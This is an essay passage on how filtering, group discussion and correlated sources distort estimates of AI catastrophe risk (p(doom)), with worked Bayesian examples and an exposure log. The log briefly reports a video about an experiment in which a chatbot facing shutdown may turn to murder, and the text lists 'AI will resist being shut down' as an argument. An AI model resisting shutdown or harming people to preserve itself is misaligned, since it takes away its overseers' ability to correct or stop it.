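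Discussion can also weaken a shared view. If five people all know the same three arguments for catastrophe but each has a different private doubt, sharing what they think will give each person four new doubts and no new arguments for catastrophe.

That only works if people mention their doubts, and they often don't. Stasser and Titus (1985) had groups discuss candidates in a simulated political caucus after giving each member partial information that made the best candidate look worse than the others. The groups could have identified the best candidate by combining what they knew, but they tended to choose whoever most members had preferred at the start. Stasser and Titus argued that groups focus on information that everyone already has and on information that supports what members already prefer. The table therefore shows what a group could learn if its members shared everything. A real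 group will usually learn less, and private doubts are among the things its members are most likely to leave unsaid.

### When organizers balance the discussion

In a *deliberative poll*, organizers survey a random sample of people, give them balanced briefing materials, have them discuss the subject in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again. In *Deliberative Distortions?*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues analyzed 21 of these polls, on subjects ranging from foreign policy to health care, with 5,736 participants in 372 small groups. They counted each group's view on each issue as a separate case, for a total of 2,601.

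The group's average moved toward the nearer end of the scale in only 45.4% of cases. On a scale from 0 to 1, it moved an average of 0.022 toward the middle. Participants changed their minds by about a fifth of the scale on average, but not consistently toward the extremes.

Some of the movement toward the middle may be a statistical artifact. If a small group's first answers lean one way partly by chance, its second answers will probably lean less, even if nobody has learned anything. This could hide slight polarization, but probably not polarization that was strong and consistent.

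Deliberative polls differ from a conversation among allies in several ways. Organizers assign people to groups at random, so a group will usually contain some disagreement. Briefing materials and expert panels can supply arguments that no member knew. Moderators don't ask groups to reach a decision or consensus, and they discourage votes and announcements of overall positions. Participants give their final opinions in anonymous questionnaires, which reduces the pressure to match the group. A reading group that begins by asking everyone for their p(doom) increases that pressure, because members learn the group's norm before they have discussed any arguments.

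Luskin and colleagues did not vary these features one at a time, so their data can't show which matters most. Few of the groups started out like-minded, so the polls don't contradict the Colorado result. James Fishkin, one of the researchers, directs the Stanford lab that runs such polls, so he has a stake in their reputation.

Discussion can make a group's views more extreme without making them worse. Luskin and colleagues judge a discussion by whether it brings people closer to the views they would hold with unlimited information and time to think. Ignorance and inattention keep many people near the middle of a scale, and weighing the evidence carefully could move them away from it. A well-run discussion should raise most people's p(doom) if AI is very dangerous and lower it if the danger is negligible.

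### Deliberative polls about AI

Stanford's lab has run at least three deliberative polls about AI, none about catastrophe. The largest, which Meta helped organize in October 2023, concerned how chatbots should behave. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) covers 1,545 participants in four countries and a control group of 1,108 who answered the surveys without joining the discussions. An advisory committee vetted the briefing materials, which gave arguments for and against 38 proposals.

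| Share saying AI has a positive impact | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 77.6% | 81.7% |
| Spain | 65.8% | 74.6% |
| Germany | 56.4% | 61.0% |
| United States | 49.8% | 54.4% |

In Brazil, Spain and Germany, most participants were already positive about AI, and that majority grew. Balanced briefings evidently don't prevent a group from moving further toward the side it favored. The discussions may not have been the only cause, because these figures aren't adjusted for changes in the control group, and the share of participants who had used ChatGPT or a similar tool also rose by 7 to 12 points. In Spain and the United States, agreement that chatbots reproduce biases in their training data rose by more than 11 points, so participants didn't simply become more enthusiastic. Chatbot users and non-users also generally moved closer together on the proposals, much as the evenly matched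 subgroups had in Vinokur and Burnstein's experiments.

Even this poll's participants were a selected group. Only about a third of the people the polling firm interviewed were interested in taking part, and 39% of those the organizers then invited turned up. Chang and colleagues weighted the results to match each country's population by age, gender and education, but this can't fully correct for a lack of interest in AI among the people who stayed away.

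The two later polls were smaller. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 poll in which 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed a Colorado law on algorithms that make decisions about people, for instance in housing and health care. The lab's *People Shaping AI* describes a November poll in which 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents, which act on a user's behalf. They favored agents for low-risk tasks but were open to medical and financial uses with safeguards, such as requiring the user's approval before an agent completes an action. Meta and Microsoft were among the companies that collaborated on the November poll.

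These polls mostly asked what companies and governments should do, whereas p(doom) is an estimate of what will happen. A deliberative poll on catastrophe would also need briefing materials that both concerned and skeptical experts accepted as fair. That would be difficult because some skeptics object to treating extinction as the main question.

### A book talk at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Harvard physics teacher Greg Kestin and MIRI president Nate Soares, is the closest thing to a before-and-after study of p(doom). In March 2026, Soares gave a 13-minute public talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, including the possibility that language models are easier to align because they learn from human writing. The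 audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

About 180 people attended, and Kestin and Soares matched before-and-after surveys from 89 of them. The median estimate of the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. The survey offered only seven ranges, so this 20-point shift overstates the change. Of the 89 people, 54 stayed in the same range, and the mean, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

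The people who knew least about the subject moved most. The table leaves out the one person who had heard nothing about it before.

| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

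Nine of the people with little familiarity changed their answers, and all nine moved up. If each had been equally likely to move either way, the chance of all nine moving up would have been 1 in 512. Only two experts changed their answers, and both moved down. That would happen by chance one time in four, so it is very weak evidence that the event made experts less worried.

Persuasive arguments theory would predict this pattern, since the experts had presumably already heard most of the arguments. But newcomers may also be less committed to their views. Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event, so some attendees may have said they had known little because they had just learned a lot. The result for experts is consistent with Field's finding that short warnings about AI did not clearly change AI experts' opinions, though both samples were small.

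The attendees had chosen to spend an evening on a book whose title says that everyone will die. Before the talk, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll. The study therefore shows how the event affected people willing to attend, and a random sample might have reacted differently.

Also, 40 of the 129 people who completed the first survey did not complete the second. If those 40 were the least impressed and left early, the results exaggerate the event's effect. The same bias arises when people who doubt an argument stop listening before the end. If none of the 40 changed their estimates, the average rise across all 129 was about 4.4 points instead of 6.4.

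Soares wrote the book, gave the talk and helped write the study, and presumably hoped to find that the talk worked. That is a reason to interpret the results carefully, though not to think the numbers are wrong, and the paper discusses many of its own weaknesses. The share of people who felt very or completely confident in their estimates rose from 17% to 28%, and Kestin and Soares take the link between rising estimates and rising confidence as evidence that people really updated their beliefs. But people can also become more confident after hearing a persuasive, one-sided case, so this doesn't show that their new estimates were better.

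There was no control group either. A comparison with people who heard a talk on another subject would have shown how much answers drift when people take the same survey twice in one evening. A comparison with people who heard a good skeptic would have been even more informative, because a similar fall in their estimates would have suggested that audiences tend to move toward whoever is speaking.

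The estimates are hard to compare with an ordinary p(doom) because respondents had to assume that AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". Someone could answer 70% on that assumption but think there is an even chance that governments will step in and remove the danger, which would make their p(doom) 35%. The assumption was the same both times, so it can't explain why the estimates rose, though it may help explain why they were so high.

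The study found persuasion of a selected audience, which is different from group polarization. The attendees listened to a speaker and asked questions, but did not discuss the subject in groups. They also disagreed more than a like-minded group would. Before the event, 43% put the risk below 40%, and the average was almost exactly in the middle of the scale, so the group did not clearly lean either way.

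The same survey would be poor at detecting polarization among skeptics, because its lowest answer was "under 5%". If a skeptical group talked its average down from 2% to 0.2%, every member might tick the same box before and after. Measured in odds, that drop is as large a change as a concerned group moving from 50% to 91%.

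## How far a known filter should change one's probability

A reader who discovers that a newsletter, a course or a circle of friends has been filtering the arguments they see knows that their view of AI risk may be off, but not by how much. They can estimate the error with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence, after guessing how often the filter lets different kinds of argument through. The numbers in the example below are invented, because nobody has measured how often arguments about AI risk point the right way, but the example still shows how large the correction can be and which guesses matter most.

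### The calculation without a filter

Suppose the risk from AI is either high or low. If it is high, 60% of the arguments people write point toward danger. If it is low, 40% still do, because writers make mistakes and some evidence is misleading.

The *likelihood ratio* of a piece of evidence is its probability if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Here the claim is that the risk is high. An argument that points toward danger has a likelihood ratio of 0.6 divided by 0.4, or 1.5. An argument that points the other way has a ratio of 0.4 divided by 0.6, or about 0.67, so each argument against danger cancels one argument for it.

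A reader has met eight arguments for danger and two against, each of which shifts the odds by a factor of 1.5. The two against cancel two of the eight, leaving six arguments for danger, and 1.5 to the sixth power is about 11.4. If the reader started with a 10% probability that the risk is high, the odds were 1 to 9. Multiplying by 11.4 gives odds of 11.4 to 9, or a probability of 56%.

That figure is the probability that the risk is high, which is not the same as p(doom). If "high" means a 50% chance of catastrophe and "low" means a 1% chance, the reader's p(doom) has risen from about 6% to 28%.

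### The calculation with a filter

Now suppose the ten arguments came through a filter that lets through every argument that AI is dangerous and a quarter of the arguments that it isn't. The table shows what happens to 100 written arguments under this filter.

| | If the risk is high | If the risk is low |
|---|---|---|
| Written: for danger / against | 60 / 40 | 40 / 60 |
| Reach the reader: for danger / against | 60 / 10 | 40 / 15 |
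| Share of arriving arguments that are for danger | 85.7% | 72.7% |

The reader should expect to meet mostly arguments for danger whether or not the risk is high. Each argument for danger that reaches the reader now has a likelihood ratio of only 85.7 divided by 72.7, or 1.18. Each argument against has a ratio of 14.3 divided by 27.3, or 0.52, and counts for more than it did before because it got through a filter that stops most arguments of its kind. Eight arguments for danger and two against give a combined ratio of 1.18⁸ × 0.52², or about 1.02, which raises the probability that the risk is high from 10% to 10.2%.

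The ten arguments are almost no evidence about whether the risk is high or low, because 80% of them argue for danger, which is about midway between the 86% expected if the risk is high and the 73% expected if it is low. If the filter had let through half of the arguments against danger, the expected shares would have been 75% and 57%. The observed 80% fits the high-risk share much better, so the likelihood ratio would have been about 3.0 and the reader's final probability of high risk would have been 25%.

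The correction depends only on the ratio between the two pass rates. If a newsletter editor prints 80% of the arguments for danger and 20% of those against, the correction is the same as if the editor printed all of the arguments for danger and a quarter of those against.

The same method works for someone whose feed favors skeptics and who has seen two arguments for danger and eight against. This table shows each reader's final probability after starting at 10%.

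| Share of the disfavored side's arguments that gets through | Eight for danger, two against | Two for danger, eight against |
|---|---|---|
| All (no filter) | 56% | 1.0% |
| Half | 25% | 3.6% |
| A quarter | 10.2% | 9.8% |
| A tenth | 4.4% | 21% |

A naive skeptic, who ignores the filter, falls to about 1%. If the filter really passed only a quarter of the arguments for danger, this mistake is as large in odds as the naive concerned reader's 56%. It may be easier to overlook because it moves the estimate by 9 percentage points instead of 46.

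In the last row, a reader who has mostly met arguments for danger should end up less worried than before reading any of them. The filter stops nine in ten opposing arguments, so if two of the ten arguments the reader met were opposing, there must be many more that the reader didn't see. Milder filters can have the same effect. If a quarter of opposing arguments get through, a reader who has met seven arguments for danger and three against should drop from 10% to about 5%.

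### What the calculation assumes

The size of the change depends heavily on the filter's pass rate. A reader usually has to guess this rate, but a record of how each item arrived can narrow the guess. A reader who thinks pass rates of a half and a quarter are equally likely should end up with a probability of about 15%.

The example also treats every argument as equally strong, but real filters select for quality as well as direction. If a concerned editor prints only the silliest objections because they are easy to answer, the two that got through deserve less weight than the calculation gives them. They deserve more if the editor tries to be fair by printing only the best objections.

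A third assumption is that the total number of arguments the reader met is uninformative. This fails if the reader knows how many were written, because they can then work out how many are missing. Suppose writers produced 16 arguments and the reader met eight, all for danger. The filter passes every argument for danger, so the other eight must be against. The two sides cancel and the reader should stay at 10%. If writers produced only 12, four were against, the likelihood ratio is 1.5⁴, or about 5.1, and the reader should go up to 36%.

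Finally, the example assumes that the arguments are independent, so that each one adds new information about whether the risk is high. This assumption is doubtful for both camps, because many writers on AI risk have read, taught or employed one another.

### Ten authors who learned from one another

Suppose ten authors each estimate the risk and a reader averages their estimates. If the authors make unrelated errors, the errors tend to cancel, and the variance of the average (the typical size of its squared error) is a tenth of a single author's. If they share a teacher or a favorite thought experiment, some errors will point the same way and survive the averaging. When every pair of authors' errors has a correlation of r, the variance of the average of n estimates is (1 + (n − 1)r)/n times a single author's. The n authors are therefore worth as much as this number of independent ones:

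n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Survey statisticians make a similar adjustment when they interview several people in one neighborhood. With ten authors and a correlation of 0.5, their formula gives 10 divided by 5.5, or about 1.8 independent authors. Adding more authors from the same circle hardly helps, because at that correlation even a thousand would count as just under two.

The formula is meant for averaging estimates, so it is only a rough guide to counting arguments. In the original example, it reduces eight arguments for danger with a correlation of 0.5 to about 1.8. If the two arguments against came from unconnected people, the two sides would nearly cancel, and the reader would end at about 9% without any filter. A skeptic who has read eight articles restating Narayanan and Kapoor's case should make the same reduction.

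Nobody knows the value of r for writers on AI risk. It is probably higher among writers who cite the same few essays than among those who reached similar views from different evidence. But learning from someone can remove errors. If one researcher found a mistake in another's argument and both then changed their minds, their later agreement is stronger evidence than the formula suggests.

### How often people ignore what is missing

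These corrections only help someone who notices that arguments are missing. *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) tested whether people notice when the filter is simple and they know how it works. A computer drew six numbers, each equally likely to be 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 or 150, and participants earned more for estimating the average accurately. Each participant saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then revealed every remaining number on the side they had guessed, plus others if needed to make at least three, and hid the rest. Someone who had guessed "above" could infer that each hidden number was below 100, and so 70 on average. Participants had to answer questions about these rules correctly before starting.

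In one round, the visible numbers were 150, 110, 150 and 110, which average 130. Counting the two hidden numbers as 70 each brings the estimate down to 110. The median participant answered 120. A comparison group saw the same four numbers plus a 70 in place of each hidden one, and their median answer was 110, so difficulty with the arithmetic doesn't explain the first group's error.

About half of the participants answered by an identifiable rule, and 87% of these either corrected fully for the hidden numbers or made no correction and averaged the visible ones. Six practice rounds in which people learned the right answers did not help. An on-screen reminder to think about the hidden numbers cut the neglect by about half, which suggests that many people had simply not thought of them.

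Enke also found that people neglected the missing numbers more when the visible ones were harder to average, even though the missing ones were no harder to work out. Someone struggling through a technical paper on AI deception may similarly have little attention left to ask which papers they haven't seen.

Other experiments had similar results. In *The illusion of information adequacy*, Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024) gave some of their 1,261 participants only about half of the information relevant to a hypothetical situation, and these participants tended to assume they had enough. In *Everyday Econometricians*, Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024) found strong evidence of selection neglect in an investment game where players could learn from other people's results. The bias was worse when the other people were more sophisticated, presumably because good investors avoid bad projects, so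 the results that players can see are more favourable. It was milder when the players' information was more closely correlated.

None of these experiments was about AI. Unlike Enke's participants, newsletter readers do not get a written explanation of the selection rules, so they might neglect missing arguments more than the participants neglected missing numbers. However, people in a heated dispute may be quick to notice filters that favor their opponents.

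### Arguments one knows exist but has not read

A person can also know that opposing arguments exist without knowing what they are. In *Unpossessed evidence*, Milburn imagines a 16-year-old named Pat who spends months studying a book by the psychologist B. F. Skinner. Pat finds no flaw in Skinner's theory, behaviorism, and comes to believe it. Then Pat hears that the linguist Noam Chomsky attacked the theory and convinced some scientists, but doesn't learn what Chomsky said. It no longer seems reasonable for Pat to be so sure.

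Many people who have taken one course on AI safety, or read one book debunking it, are in Pat's position. They have understood a case, looked for flaws and found none, but they know that informed people reject it for reasons they haven't read.

The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne has argued that such *unpossessed evidence* threatens many beliefs. One of his arguments is that people who have probably missed something that would undermine a belief have a reason to give it up, unless they can find a reason not to. Another is about whether their evidence is a fair sample. In the definition Milburn quotes, a sample is fair if every possible sample of that size was equally likely to be drawn. A filter makes a person's sample unfair by definition. But the worked example suggests that an unfair sample can still be useful to someone who knows how unfair it is, since the reader whose filter stopped half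 the opposing arguments still learned something.

Milburn's objection to the first argument is that lacking most of the evidence doesn't show that the missing part contains anything damaging. A philosopher who has read almost none of the research on smoking can still be confident that heavy smoking is linked to lung disease. That confidence would be in doubt only if the philosopher had some reason to think the unread studies point the other way. Milburn still thinks the problem is real, but because of a different argument, about respectable evidence against a belief.

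Concerned and skeptical readers both have reason to think that arguments they haven't read about AI catastrophe could change their minds, because researchers who know far more of the literature have come to opposite conclusions. This differs from the case of a nonsmoker, who can reasonably assume that unread studies of tobacco wouldn't change his mind about smoking.

How much to adjust depends on what the reader expects to find. A person's probability should already equal the average of the values it might take after they read more, weighted by how likely they think each value is. Suppose a concerned reader with a p(doom) of 50% thinks the best skeptical work is equally likely to leave it at 50% or cut it to 20%. Their p(doom) should be the average, 35%, before they read that work. A skeptic at 1% might think there is a one-in-ten chance that the best case for concern would raise their p(doom)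 to 20%, and that it would otherwise stay at 1%. Their p(doom) should then be 2.9%. Someone who thinks the unread work is equally likely to raise or lower their estimate by the same amount has no reason to change it beforehand, though they still have a reason to read the work.

Philosophers disagree about whether evidence a person lacks can make a belief unreasonable. Some who think it can rely on examples that Gilbert Harman published in 1973. Goldberg argues in *Unpossessed evidence revisited* that they misread Harman, who thought missing evidence could stop a person from knowing something but would leave the belief justified. This dispute matters less for p(doom), since few people claim to know what AI will do.

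### "You only think that because of where you studied"

In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen chose to study at Oxford instead of Harvard. He later noticed that Oxford-trained philosophers of his generation tended to accept the distinction between *analytic* truths, which are true because of what words mean, and *synthetic* truths, which depend on how the world is, while Harvard-trained philosophers tended to reject it. Both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen was disturbed to think that he held his view because he had gone to Oxford, since that is no reason to think the view is true.

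*Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova 2016) argues that learning of an influence on one's beliefs sometimes calls for less confidence and sometimes doesn't. In one example, someone in a laboratory reads data on pet therapy and concludes that it works. The experimenters then reveal that they used subliminal cues to make half of the participants misread the data. The participant now has a 50% chance of being in that half and should become less sure. They can't dismiss this by reasoning that pet therapy does work, so they must have been in the other half. The experimenters might in theory have been manipulated too, but they have no particular reason to think so, and the mere possibility of error doesn't require them to become less confident.

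Vavova's rule is that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. A reason is independent if it doesn't rely on the belief or the arguments for it. By this standard Cohen should have worried, because he considered Oxford and Harvard equally good at training philosophers, and at least one university's group had to be wrong. He could have relaxed if, for example, Harvard's professors had been so charismatic that their students believed whatever they were told, and Oxford's had been dull.

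A concerned reader who is told "you only fear AI because you took that course" should set aside the arguments about misaligned AI and consider how they came to their view. If they would have expected to learn just as much at a machine-learning laboratory, and would probably have left it unworried, they have a reason to be less confident. The same test applies to a skeptic who is told "you only dismiss it because your colleagues find the subject embarrassing." Neither passes the test by answering "I was lucky to meet sensible people," because that answer assumes their own view is right.

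Either reader might pass by finding a flaw in the other route. The concerned reader could point out that most of the experts in Field's survey had barely heard of instrumental convergence. The skeptic could reply that safety courses recruit people for safety careers and that doubters tend to drop out. Both points are legitimate under Vavova's rule because neither assumes anything about how dangerous AI is. But what people know about the other camp's biases has also reached them through a filter. A reader who can list three reasons to distrust the other community and none to distrust their own should suspect that the filter produced the imbalance.

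Vavova rejects a stricter rule, under which people must lower their confidence unless they can show independently that they are reliable. That rule leads to doubt about everything, because someone who had to set aside all their beliefs would have nothing left to judge with.

As Vavova describes White's position in *You just believe that because* (2010), Cohen should be troubled that capable philosophers disagree with him, and the story about universities gives him no further reason for doubt. Vavova answers that if a dictator had brainwashed everyone, people would still have grounds for doubt even though nobody disagreed. On White's account, someone with a high or low p(doom) should look at how many able people disagree and how good they are, while on Vavova's, someone whose whole circle agreed would still need to ask how the circle came to its view.

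Cohen's case also differs from a filtered information diet because the Oxford and Harvard students had met the same arguments and weighed them differently. Correcting for a filter's pass rate accounts for arguments a person never received, but not for habits of judgment they picked up from a community, such as finding thought experiments persuasive or trusting only measurements. Vavova admits that her rule doesn't say how far to revise, and that people sometimes can't correct for an influence because they don't know how it affected them.

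Readers who suspect a filter but can't quantify its effect can still act on the suspicion. Yarandi (2023), in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, describes "gray cases", in which learning where a belief came from is worrying but not enough to justify giving it up. Yarandi argues that the discovery gives a person reason to investigate further. Many of these readers probably face a gray case.

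### Correcting too much

Some readers react to all this by distrusting arguments altogether. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, Alexander (2019) recalls reading Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around cosmic disasters, and finding him obviously correct. The rebuttals then seemed obviously correct, and so did the rebuttals to the rebuttals. Alexander stopped going back and forth after reading several other cranks, who were almost as persuasive as Velikovsky but contradicted one another. He concluded that he couldn't judge arguments in this field and decided to believe the archaeology professors.

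Alexander says that if false arguments sound just as convincing as true ones, then being convinced has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the correct Bayesian response is to keep one's prior. He limits this policy mostly to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. He also thinks it has a drawback, because only people who never learned to ignore strange arguments can discover that something everyone believes is wrong.

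Deferring to experts is harder on AI catastrophe, because researchers' estimates vary too widely to give a reader a settled view. A reader who deferred to experts in general still couldn't be nearly certain either way. Picking one expert to defer to would bring back the original problem, since the filter probably influenced the reader's choice.

Keeping a prior is also different from treating a dispute as even. The number of camps in a debate doesn't determine how probable each one's view is. A reader who started at 10% and moved to 50% on learning that their arguments were filtered has multiplied their odds by nine without any evidence. That is nearly as large a jump as the naive reader made by taking eight arguments for danger at face value. A skeptic who started at 1% would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of 99 to justify moving to 50%.

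Another way to overcorrect is to apply the same correction repeatedly. A reader who has lowered their p(doom) from 50% to 35% because of arguments they haven't read might notice that they still haven't read them and lower it again. The second reduction is a mistake because the first already took the unread arguments into account. Milburn compares this to someone who allows for the tiny chance that a lack of oxygen is confusing them, then allows for it again and again until they doubt that they are sitting in their office.

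Discarding everything from a biased source means losing the proofs and experimental results that Sempere still found persuasive. Readers who can check this evidence can learn from it even if an advocate chose it, but they should still ask which experiments the advocate left out.

### Filters that favor the truth

A filter might also be lopsided because one side is right. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey has asked what someone reading about climate change and wildlife would gain by clicking through to a climate change denier's view. Jeremy Fantl argues that people should want to be in an echo chamber that leads to true beliefs. *What's so bad about echo chambers?* (2023) sets out both arguments before rejecting them. It uses "echo chamber" more loosely than Nguyen does, for settings where opposing voices are missing or drowned out.

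A reader who was sure of having such a filter should correct in the opposite direction. Suppose an editor can tell whether the risk is high, and passes on every argument for the correct side but only a quarter of the arguments for the other. A reader who has seen eight arguments for danger and two against should then raise their probability of high risk from 10% to more than 99.9%.

But an editor who always favors danger would send the same ten arguments. Suppose the reader thinks there is a 50% chance that they have this editor and a 50% chance that they have the one who favors the truth. If the risk is high, both editors send the same mix. If the risk is low, only the biased editor is likely to send it. The mix is therefore only about twice as probable if the risk is high as if it is low, and the reader should end at about 18%. A skeptic with the opposite mix and the same doubts about the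 editor should end at about 5%.

A reader therefore needs a reason to trust an editor other than agreeing with them. Lackey's reader has one, because climate scientists have a long record of measurements and predictions that others have checked. An editor of writing on AI risk may have a record on narrower questions, such as how fast AI would improve at mathematics. Being right about those is some evidence of good judgment, but someone could predict AI's progress accurately and still be wrong about whether it ends in catastrophe.

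*What's so bad about echo chambers?* argues that even a filter that favors the truth has a drawback, because people inside it don't develop the varied reasons they would need to answer a challenge. A reader in that position could have the right p(doom) and still be unable to tell, when first meeting a well-read opponent, whether the opponent had found a real mistake.

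## Keeping a record of how one's exposure was selected

To correct for a filter, a person has to estimate how often it lets each kind of argument through. Memory is a poor basis for that estimate, because few people can say months later how they came across an article. An *exposure log* records what a person read on a subject and how each item reached them.

### What to write down

Each book, post, video or conversation gets one row. The reader notes its main claim in a few words and its stance, which is "concerned" if it supports a high probability of AI catastrophe, "skeptical" if it supports a low one, and "neither" otherwise. They add the author's employer and funders if these are easy to find, who or what delivered the item, and why they opened it. It helps to fill in these last two entries before reading, while the reason is still fresh. Afterward, the reader records whether they finished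 the item and how far it moved their p(doom).

Items the reader abandoned also belong in the log, because someone who finishes every warning and gives up on every rebuttal is filtering their own exposure.

The log below belongs to an imaginary reader who took BlueDot's *AGI Strategy* course in spring 2026, follows several safety researchers on X and started with a p(doom) of 10%. The ten items are real, but the routes, reasons and reactions are invented.

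| Item and claim | Stance | Affiliation or funder | Delivered by | Why opened | Finished | Change in p(doom), points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Common Ground": where two opposed camps agree | Neither | *AI 2027* team; Narayanan and Kapoor | Course | Assigned | Yes | 0 |
| "AI as Normal Technology": institutions will slow AI's effects | Skeptical | Academics | Link in "Common Ground" | Curiosity | No | −1 |
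| Video summary of *AI 2027*: superhuman AI may come within years | Concerned | 80,000 Hours | Course | Assigned | Yes | +2 |
| "Gradual disempowerment" summary: people could slowly lose all leverage | Concerned | BlueDot | Course | Assigned | Yes | +1 |
| Drew Spartz's video: a chatbot facing shutdown may turn to murder | Concerned | Not checked | YouTube | Title | Yes | +1 |
| Jacob Coxon's post: AI's builders think it could kill everyone | Concerned | Formerly Anthropic | X | Top of feed | Yes | +3 |
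| Evan Hubinger's post: the risk within a decade is above 10% | Concerned | Anthropic | X | Reply to Coxon | Yes | +3 |
| Semafor article: AI pioneers back Hubinger | Concerned | News site | X | Headline | Yes | +2 |
| Shendruk's newsletter: extinction percentages have no data behind them | Skeptical | Not checked | Friend | Friend asked for an opinion | Yes | −1 |
| "The missing quadrant": institutions will set the pace of change | Skeptical | Academics | Web search | Looking for critics | Yes | −2 |

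Six of the ten items are concerned, three are skeptical and one is neither. Four came from the course, counting the essay the reader reached through a link in an assigned text, three came from X, and one each came from YouTube, a friend and a web search. All six concerned items came from the course or a feed, where other people or an algorithm chose what the reader saw. The reader found the three skeptical items by following a link, answering a friend and running a search.

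These ten items have about six independent origins. Coxon's post prompted Hubinger's, and Semafor reported on the support for Hubinger, so those three count as one. The two pieces on institutions share two authors and also count as one. "Common Ground" adds no new origin because both groups of its authors appear elsewhere in the log. That leaves four concerned origins and two skeptical ones. Spartz's video was about an Anthropic experiment, so counting everything from Anthropic as one origin would leave three concerned and two skeptical.

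The concerned items added 12 points to the reader's p(doom) and the skeptical ones subtracted four, leaving it at 18%. Eight of the 12 points came from the exchange that Coxon started. If the reader had counted that exchange once, at three points, they would have finished at 13%. Some of the extra five points may be justified, because the Semafor article quoted researchers the reader had not heard from before. A skeptic who subscribes to Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter could likewise log a dozen persuasive essays and find that they all have the same origin.

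A single balance score would leave out most of this. *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?* (2026) measures the political diversity of news recommendations by their *entropy*, which is 0 when every item has the same stance and 1 when all stances are equally common. With three possible stances, the log above scores 0.82, which seems balanced, but it would score the same if six items were skeptical and three were concerned.

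### Would it have arrived if it had argued the opposite?

For each item, the reader can guess the chance that it would still have reached them if it had argued the opposite but had the same kind of author, the same quality and the same amount of publicity. The imaginary reader might guess as follows for the six concerned items.

| Item | Imagined opposite | Chance of arriving |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* video | A scenario in which AI progress stalls harmlessly | 10% |
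| "Gradual disempowerment" summary | A summary of why people will keep their leverage | 10% |
| Spartz's video | A chatbot facing shutdown accepts it calmly | 10% |
| Coxon's post | An employee resigns because colleagues exaggerate the danger | 30% |
| Hubinger's post | Anthropic's head of alignment science calls the risk negligible | 50% |
| Semafor article | AI pioneers reject a colleague's warning | 50% |

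The first two get low figures because their opposites would be of little use in a lesson on pathways to harm. Hubinger's gets a higher figure because the worried researchers the reader follows would probably have shared a reassuring post to argue with it.

The six guesses average 27%, which is a rough estimate of the ratio between the filter's two pass rates used in the correction. If an item's opposite could never have reached the reader, the item may still contain a good experiment that the reader can check. But the fact that it argues for danger is not evidence of danger, because only arguments for danger could have got through.

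The question is just as awkward for items the reader searched for. Someone who searches for critics of AI doom will find critics, so "The missing quadrant" was far more likely to turn up than a warning.

These figures are guesses, and people may be too generous to sources they like. Still, in Leung and Urminsky's experiments, none of which were about AI risk, imagining the opposite search reduced the effect of slanted search terms.

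### Estimating how many arguments are missing

A log contains only the arguments a person has encountered. Ecologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many fish live in a lake, because they can catch only some of them. They use a method called *capture-recapture*, in which they tag the fish they catch, release them and later catch a second batch. If most of the second batch have tags, the first catch must have included most of the fish in the lake.

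To apply this to AI risk, two people independently list every argument they know about whether AI will cause a catastrophe. Suppose the lists hold 20 and 15 arguments and share 10. The first person has listed 10 of the second person's 15, or two-thirds. If the second list is a fair sample of all the arguments, the first person has listed two-thirds of those as well, so 20 is two-thirds of the total:

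estimated total = 20 × 15 / 10 = 30

Together, the two people have listed 25 different arguments, since 10 appear on both lists, and about five are missing. If the lists share only five arguments, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 5, or 60. The two people have then listed 30, and half are missing.

Estimates from lists this short are uncertain. Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, derived formulas for the number of items that two searchers have both missed and for the uncertainty in that number. If the lists share 10 arguments, the formulas give about 7 missing arguments, with a standard deviation of 5. If the lists share 5, they give about 35, with a standard deviation of 24. The method works better on long lists with a large overlap. In a medical review Webster and Kemp examined, one author found 177 relevant papers, another found 265, and 171 were on both lists.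 The two authors found 271 papers in total, and the formulas suggest they missed only about four.

*Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026), which applies newer versions of the method to deaths in Gaza, lists four assumptions behind the simple version: the population doesn't change between samples, each member is equally likely to appear, the samples are independent, and nobody mistakes one member for another. Arguments about AI risk don't fit any of these assumptions well. Writers keep producing new arguments, and some are far better known than others. It is also unclear whether "AI will resist being shut down" and "AI will seek to preserve itself" are one argument or two.

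The most serious problem arises when both lists come from the same community. Suppose 60 arguments exist but only 30 circulate in that community. Two members who list 20 and 15 of those 30 will have about 10 in common, so the formula gives a total of 30, which covers only the arguments circulating in their community and misses the other 30. Webster and Kemp warn that their method fails worst in this situation, when some items are much harder to find than the rest and both searchers miss most of them.

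Taking the lists from opposing communities can cause the reverse error. Suppose each side circulates 30 of the 60 arguments and only 10 circulate on both sides. Lists of 20 and 15 will share three or four arguments, and the formula will estimate a total of about 90. A reader could make both comparisons, but the true number need not lie between the two results.

A reader with no partner can use their own log to get a rough minimum for the number of arguments they have missed. *Knowing when to stop* (2025) estimates how many liturgical chants are missing from a catalogue using the *Chao estimator*, which relies on how often each known item turns up. In its simplest form, it squares the number of items seen exactly once and divides by twice the number seen exactly twice. A reader who has met 12 arguments once and six arguments twice is missing at least 12² / (2 × 6), or 12 arguments. A log full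 of repetition will make this lower bound even lower.

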